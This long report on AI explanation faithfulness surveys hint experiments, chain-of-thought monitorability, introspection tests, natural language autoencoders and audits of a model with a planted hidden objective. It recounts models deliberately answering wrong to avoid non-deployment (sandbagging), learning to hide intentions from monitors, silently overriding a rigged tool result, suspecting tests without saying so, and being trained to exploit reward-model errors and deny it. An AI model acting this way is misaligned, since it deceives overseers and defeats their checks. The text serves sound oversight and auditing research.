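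To test this, they replaced the planted answer with a small calculation. For example, the hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with each letter standing for a number, starting with A as 0 and B as 1. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which makes the answer C. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test with their eleven models. For most of them, silent use of the hint fell close to the level expected by chance. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 percentage points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but its text almost always showed the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether models that ignored the hint were unable to work it out or became less willing to use it once they had to write out the calculation.

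Whether a task requires written working depends on the model. For hints that involved multiplying long numbers, writing out the working improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The task has a shortcut, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder after division by 4. A safety case based on one model's need for written working may therefore fail for a stronger model, or for one that has found a shortcut.

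The models often wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues point out that if models are not forced to show their working, later training could stop them doing so. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about reasoning text in general in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They consider it a rare but fragile opportunity to oversee AI systems, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Developers could lose this opportunity by training models to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Earlier OpenAI experiments found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving.

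METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also found in 2025 that reasoning text was highly informative when models needed it to use a complicated clue. Many defenders of reasoning text make a narrower claim than faithfulness. They claim monitorability, meaning that a reader can tell some particular thing about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that this depends on the incriminating reasoning appearing in the text, in a form a monitor can read, whenever a model carries out a harmful action that requires reasoning.

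Guan and colleagues measured monitorability in 24 test environments. A monitor that saw only the reasoning text did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. In one test, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The model's reasoning text included "So choose C to be wrong." Without that text, its wrong answer to a hard question would have looked like an honest mistake.

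The monitor did worse when an agent falsely reported finishing a task after its tools failed, perhaps because a false report like this takes no complicated reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports very low monitorability on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes. However, OpenAI found that the reasoning models it tested had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning text, even when they knew it was being monitored. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, though a model can leave out a cause without trying to hide it.

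Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint experiments because any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so a missing hint may show only that the text is incomplete. They found that disclosure rose to as much as 90% in some settings when models could generate more text. An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer by changing the arguments that the model writes down and then follows. In that case, the written argument is a real cause of the answer, even though the hint caused the argument.

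This is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but it doesn't help the shop's manager much. If the four earlier refunds led the agent to write the line about the 30 days, the text leaves out what she most needs to know. Refusing a frequent claimant takes no calculation either, so the finding about hard tasks gives her little reason to expect the agent to mention those refunds. She can treat an explicit mention as a good lead, but if the agent doesn't mention them, she would have to edit the record and rerun it before concluding anything.

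### A language model explains a grid controller

The models in these experiments explained their own answers, but some developers attach a separate language model to an agent to explain its actions to an operator. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this setup with an agent that tracks electricity demand on the German grid and adjusts generation. The agent keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, which the researchers could read at each step. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini received the latest reading, the agent's estimates, the forecast and the chosen action, and each wrote a one-sentence explanation.

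The researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten consecutive hours of data. This made the agent's estimate wrong by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The three language models each wrote ten explanations for this period, and none of the 30 mentioned a problem. For the last hour, GPT-4o described the agent's decision to increase generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

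These 30 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all came from one episode with one size of error. Even 30 independent cases without a warning would be compatible with a true warning rate of up to about 10%. The agent's estimate was normally off by an average of 403 megawatts, so an error of 490 may have been too small to notice. The researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The explanations also correctly stated that the agent raised generation because it believed demand was high, but they did not warn the operator that this belief was false.

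Raval and colleagues then selected 20 cases for each language model in which the agent had chosen the wrong action. They counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's second-best option went with it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models cited correct figures but presented the mistakes as caution about costs or as smoothing out demand.

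With 20 cases, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58 to 92%, and 95% with a rate from 76 to 99%. This is enough to show that all three models usually justified wrong actions under these conditions, but not that Gemini is worse, since a gap between 16 and 19 would arise by chance about a third of the time. A larger sample would not fix the other problems. The cases came from about eight days of data, and the logs do not record how the researchers chose them. The prompt also presented each action as a deliberate choice and asked for the reason, so a model that supplied one was following instructions. Asking whether the action was justified, which the researchers did not try, would be a sensible first change for anyone running such a system.

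### How an audit can discourage disclosure

An investigator can ask a model to list the factors behind a decision, then check each one by changing it and rerunning the model. Each check takes several reruns, so there may be time for only a few factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the investigator checks the factors the model called important and scores the model on those checks, the model is rewarded for leaving factors out.

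In their setup, the model rates the importance of each factor $j$ as a number $p_j$ from 0 to 1. The auditor changes the factor $n$ times and compares $p_j$ with the share of changes that altered the answer. If the true share is $\Delta_j$ and the auditor checks the factor with probability $\sigma_j$, the model's expected penalty is

$$\sigma_j\left[(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right]$$

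The first term in the brackets penalises a wrong rating. The second comes from chance variation in a small sample and penalises even an honest model.

Suppose that changing the number of earlier refunds alters the refund agent's decision half the time, and the auditor makes three changes. An honest rating of 0.5 then receives an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, when the auditor checks it. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a rating of 0 is never checked and receives no penalty. If the auditor instead picks factors without looking at the ratings, a rating of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 when checked, so the honest rating is better.

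Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always maximised its score. Under the proportional rule, it rated 36.9% of factors as zero even though they mattered. When the auditor chose factors independently of the ratings, all the agent's ratings were truthful, and when the auditor chose only 10% of its checks this way, about 98% were. Five real models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families also switched between hiding factors and reporting them, but mainly when the researchers showed them the reward for each option. They adapted much less when given only a description of the audit rule. The results suggest that training against such an audit could teach a model to hide factors, but they are weak evidence that current models already do so for this reason.

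Checking factors that a model rated as zero is useful even if the model has no incentive to hide them. In one of the study's examples, Helen does badly on the maths questions in an interview, John does well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers that John is good at maths. It rated gender as irrelevant, but its answer changed when the researchers swapped the candidates' identities. That may not be bias, because the correct answer would also change if the swap exchanged who did well. The auditor has to make sure that an edit changes only the factor being tested.

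### Asking a model about its internal states

The manager could also ask the agent directly what influenced it. OpenAI found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made behaviour easier to detect, but that the models revealed more in the reasoning they wrote before replying than in the reply. A reply can also describe a standard method that the model did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it described carrying the 1. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines a harder case. It plants text in the model's own reasoning, such as a made-up reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and tests whether the model discloses that text's influence.

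To test whether a model can report an internal state, an experimenter needs to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created known states by recording the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. In successful cases, it reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

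In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have used its earlier activations as well as the text, which is a limited form of introspection. The experiment also shows that a report based on internal states can still be a confabulation.

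*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the form of the question, such as to multiple choice. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. Even a model that notices an injected concept may still not know why it took an action. These results therefore give little reason to trust a self-report, such as Claude Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation, unless other evidence supports it.

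### People do this too

Decades before the hint tests, psychologists ran similar experiments on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

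In another experiment, people memorised word pairs including "ocean–moon" and then had to name a detergent. They became about twice as likely to say Tide, but tended to say they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would be a plausible cause, without direct access to the real one. In support, they found that outsiders who only read about a situation often guessed the same causes as the people who had been in it. Language models learned from human explanations, and they can also give a plausible cause without access to the real one.

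As in the hint experiments, an incomplete report may still be partly true. The shoppers may really have found the last pair of stockings softer because of the order in which they handled them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of such reports depends on when and how people give them. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report the steps they are attending to fairly accurately, but their later explanations of why they did something are less reliable. The shop's manager has a similar reason to trust the agent's written date calculation more than its answer to "why did you refuse?"

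## Translating activations into English

When the manager asks the agent why it refused, the answer comes from a new run over the transcript. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that works from the activations of the original run instead. The method trains one language model to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and a second to turn those paragraphs back into the activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair must rebuild its input from a restricted code, but the code is ordinary text.

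### From numbers to a paragraph and back

Both models start as copies of the target, which is the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the list of numbers for one token would normally go. It then writes the description token by token, like any other language model. The second copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers. Training minimises the squared distance between this list and the original:

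$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description of it written by the verbaliser $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor $AR$ reconstructs from that description. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols are averages over many activations and descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

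To judge the result, they compare this loss with the error of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is the share of that error that the trained pair removes:

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

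A newly copied verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Claude's summaries were guesses about another model's processing, based only on the text, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

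Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately, while the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The final reconstruction scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became unreadable while the score kept rising.

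Each description takes about 500 tokens, so translating every token of a 100,000-token transcript would mean generating about 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens, so an investigator still has to choose which parts of a long transcript to translate.

### A tool that returned 492

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, so the user would have wrongly assumed that the answer came from the tool.

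The model may have misread the output, trusted its own arithmetic more, or set out to hide the discrepancy, and this transcript is consistent with all three. It is harder to tell which is right because the model's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons but also required it to report results accurately.

The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to this cached answer when it replied. Some descriptions also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

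They then checked the cached answer with an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to one token. Features for "ends with 91" were active throughout the original problem, before any tool result existed. An "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output also contributed to the reply, but less strongly.

The graph is good evidence for the cached answer because it does not depend on the verbaliser's wording. But it did not test whether the model meant to mislead anyone. The conclusion that it didn't rests on the absence of words about deception at earlier tokens, and verbalisers can miss things that a model has just written down, as happened in one of Anthropic's safety tests. It is also unclear why the model did not mention the conflict. An obvious next step would be to rerun the case without the instruction about hidden tool outputs.

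### Editing the translation

If a description captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to change what the model does by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

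The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

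Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another test avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, although the edit had not named any number. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

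### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned a test in its reasoning text. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

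Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this kind of suspicion by translating the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another model flagged any description that referred to a test, and a transcript with at least one flag counted as suspicious. That was the case for 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion there. It was also the case for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

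These percentages do not measure how often the model believed it was in a test. Randomly flagging about one description in 290 would be enough to count 16% of transcripts. But the same procedure counted a much smaller share of ordinary conversations, so the flags are unlikely to be just noise.

Because nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should have made it more or less suspicious of being tested. They compared activations from a prompt that announced a test with activations from a matched prompt that did not, and used the difference to steer the model. Steering towards the announced test raised the rate of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message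 from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it may represent an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic cannot separate these possibilities, because it removes both the artificial wording and the model's reason to suspect a test. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that only registers odd formatting might behave the same way in real use as it does in tests.

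A low rate of suspicion in the translations doesn't show that the model rarely suspected a test, either. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion openly more often than the translations revealed it, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the translations of tokens right next to the open statement did not mention a test.

### Invented details

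Verbalisers also confabulate about the text that the target model has just read. For the carrot couplet, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. With the Opus 4.6 verbaliser, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

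Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and give little weight to single details. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, which true claims did more often than false ones. Recurrence is only a modest safeguard, because neighbouring activations are similar and could cause the verbaliser to repeat a mistake. They also check claims about the input against the transcript, and look for support from another method before relying on claims about the model's reasoning.

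The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this pattern might suggest that it would fall.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result, with unsupported claims and writing defects both increasing as rebuilding improved. They also found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims made by the four verbalisers Anthropic had released for open models. For example, one passage gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a verbaliser gave it as both "Kristopher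 Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

This measure can understate the method's accuracy, because a correct statement about what the model will write next may have no support in the text so far. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time.

Some of the invented material may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied two earlier kinds of verbaliser that answer questions about activations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, the better one answered 64% correctly. The same language model also got 64% when the researchers gave it only the input text. Even if a verbaliser does well on questions like these, an investigator may therefore learn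 nothing from it beyond what is in the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of made-up people, including their favourite foods and sports. Verbalisers not trained on the biographies answered none of the questions correctly from the target's activations. When only the verbaliser had learned about these people, it still gave their details 12 to 50% of the time. A natural language autoencoder starts with two copies of the target, so the verbaliser's knowledge is much less likely to differ from the target's. But that also makes it harder to tell whether a fact in a description came from the activation or from the verbaliser.

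### Rebuilding an activation from false statements

An experiment in August 2026 tested how much the accurate rebuilding of activations depends on true descriptions. Researchers retrained a natural language autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, starting from summaries that Claude was asked to make false but related to the text. For an advert for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. By the end of training, this version explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary summaries. Yet 99.3% of the first version's statements were still implausible, meaning not true of the text. Even in the ordinary version, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

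Part of the reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. The reconstructor seems to rely most on the part of a description that deals with the last word. False statements can also help the reconstructor if they vary with the text in a regular way. By contrast, a sentence that appears in every description cannot help tell one activation from another. When the researchers ended every starting summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbaliser dropped that sentence within 100 training steps.

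*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no rebuilding score can guarantee that descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "approved" and "refused", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding. Every score would stay the same, but someone reading about the refund agent would get its decision backwards. Researchers therefore have to check for such codes separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their own models, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

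The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations that point left, right, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no better guess to make. For activations of length 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$. That average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error stays at 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the description can then help by ruling out candidates. In their tests, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation.

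Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. Of 1,517 specific claims from one of Anthropic's released verbalisers, only about 2% detectably affected how well the activation could be rebuilt when they were replaced. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction score changed little when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and collapsed when the content words were masked, which suggests that it depends more on a description's gist than on its details.

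### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The part about bad news improves the score only if it moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well if it had the same effect.

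For the refund agent, a description might read "customer with four earlier refunds, so the agent is refusing". The reconstructor could rebuild the activation well from this even if the agent refused because of the order date. Only the word "so" would be wrong, but it gives the reason for the refusal, which the manager cares about.

Defenders of the method can reply that the editing tests changed the model's behaviour, so at least some of the words correspond to causes. The translations have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the translations mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Translations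 also helped auditing agents find an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

Verbalisers can describe activations of a kind they never saw in training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Descriptions of the result contained the expected word 80 to 87% of the time at the best position, and almost never contained the subtracted word. This shows that the verbaliser can identify what is in an activation, but not that it can explain what that content does.

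Šekrst and Geld accept that the editing tests found real causes, but point out that the evidence came from watching the model after the edit, not from the rebuilding score. They suggest routinely editing the explanatory part of a description, steering the model with the difference, and checking whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. This seems a sensible use of the method, but it has limits. After the edit from "rewarded" to "penalised", for instance, the model may have changed a belief about its reward, or it may have reacted as it would to a new instruction. And if a model might be deceiving its developers, nobody has an independent record of its aims to check the description against.

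### Causes are mostly missing

In practice, the descriptions rarely mention causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether translations help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. Their team included three of the researchers behind the original method. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with translations as well.

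Neither the translations nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The descriptions almost always covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* found a similar gap using survey questions. Sood put pressure on two open models, for example by telling them that most people had chosen option C, and compared their answers with and without it. A simple classifier was then applied to the verbaliser's descriptions of the models' activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.81 for which option the pressure favoured and 0.98 for which answer the model gave, but only about 0.6 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. On that last question, a probe on the same activations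 reached 0.86 for one type of pressure, so the verbaliser had left out available information. For another type, the probe's advantage was small.

Denamganaï ran a comparable test with hints planted in the prompt. A probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. For the refund agent, this suggests that a translation might mention the four earlier refunds and the refusal without showing whether they were connected.

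### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the verbaliser. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts readable in its activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets the balance between them. An investigator can later train a new probe for these facts and use it to check what a verbaliser writes about them.

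Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using facts about whether particular words had appeared in the recent text. A new probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without the extra training. The verbaliser improved too, but fewer than half of the words it named had appeared, so the probe was the better guide. The extra training did not measurably worsen the model's ordinary text prediction.

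The developer of the shop's model could use RECAP to keep the number of earlier refunds readable, but would have to choose that fact before training. A fact that RECAP can read may still play no part in the decision, as with any probe. In Dingeto's experiment, altering the activations that held the chosen words barely changed the model's behaviour.

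## Auditing a model with a planted hidden objective

Nobody could settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 had meant to hide the tool's wrong answer, because there was no independent record of its aims. Researchers can create such a record by training a known aim into a model, and can then ask people who don't know the aim to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

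### Planting the objective

Companies often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human judgements and gives each reply a score. The chat model learns to write replies that score highly. If the reward model makes a systematic error, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, the chat model can learn to exploit it.

The researchers invented 52 such errors. They trained Claude on made-up documents about an Oxford University study that had supposedly found these errors in all reward models, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They used the other five as a test, and the model exploited those too. It would have had no reason to do so if it had only learned 47 separate habits. The 52 behaviours had only one thing in common: according to the documents, reward models scored them highly. Anthropic concluded that the model's objective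 was to get high scores.

The documents might also have taught the model the five remaining habits directly, without giving it any general objective. A later replication makes this less likely. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the process with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and removed every training example that the held-out errors applied to. Training on the other errors still made the model exploit the held-out ones more often.

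At first, Claude readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers also trained it to deny this. When a user asked the Llama model in the replication why it had written a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it initially blamed errors in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. After similar training, it called the habit "a flexible approach to communication".

### Four teams and a chocolate recipe

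Four teams then investigated Claude without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open-ended investigation, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Auditors who talked to the model found many oddities. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave the vague answer that this added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors wrote the opening of a private note for the model to continue, and its continuation sometimes revealed that it was deliberately avoiding mention of reward models.

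Three teams got the right answer. They made their breakthrough when they found the documents about the Oxford study in a sample of the training data. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model about them in detail. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Its failure doesn't show how much the data helped, because only one team worked without it and the teams also had different levels of access to the model. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

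### Reading internals or searching the data

The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes and started from the model's internals. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features it activated. One of them responded to text about errors in reward models, which led the researcher to the documents.

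When Anthropic put the same sentence into a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, the tool found the documents just as effectively. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so connecting them didn't require looking inside the model. The earlier result therefore doesn't establish that the method extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

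The model's internals were more useful for explaining a particular action. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for that recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe represent reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This connects the planted objective to a single decision, which is more than the game required.

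Even this route relied on the training data, because the autoencoder had learned its features partly from the made-up documents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditing agents in earlier work failed when their autoencoder had been trained without those documents. The Llama replication is more encouraging, because an ordinary autoencoder had a feature that was active both when the model exploited errors and when it read the documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. Nobody ran a blind game with this model, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognized that the feature was significant.

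### Automated auditors

A human team can audit the model only once, because afterwards the team knows the hidden objective. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent tended to get stuck on its first hypothesis, so the researchers also ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings.

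In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, on a model trained in the same way. They trained the translator on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original game. The 2026 success rates come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

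| Auditing agent | Could search the training data | Tools for reading internals | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, single run | Yes | Sparse autoencoder | 13% |
| 2025, many runs pooled | Yes | Sparse autoencoder | 42% |
| 2026 | No | Sparse autoencoder or none | Under 3% |
| 2026 | No | Natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |

The agents and grading differed between the two years, so the rates are comparable only within a year. In a typical success in 2026, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, translated the model's activations and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The translator started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, so some of the information in the descriptions may have come from the translator itself rather than from the activations. That matters little for discovering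 what the model has learned, but it does matter for finding out what caused one particular recipe.

The researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model errors, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Translators trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. This change seems reasonable but may have favoured the new tool.

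At a success rate of 12 to 15% per run, ten runs would have a 72 to 80% chance of finding the objective at least once, if the runs were independent. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right, without the answer key that the researchers had.

More data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the Oxford documents were, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Translations helped these agents, but not the ones with only the pretraining data, for whom a simple search worked well.

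### Fourteen behaviours and 720 hidden rules

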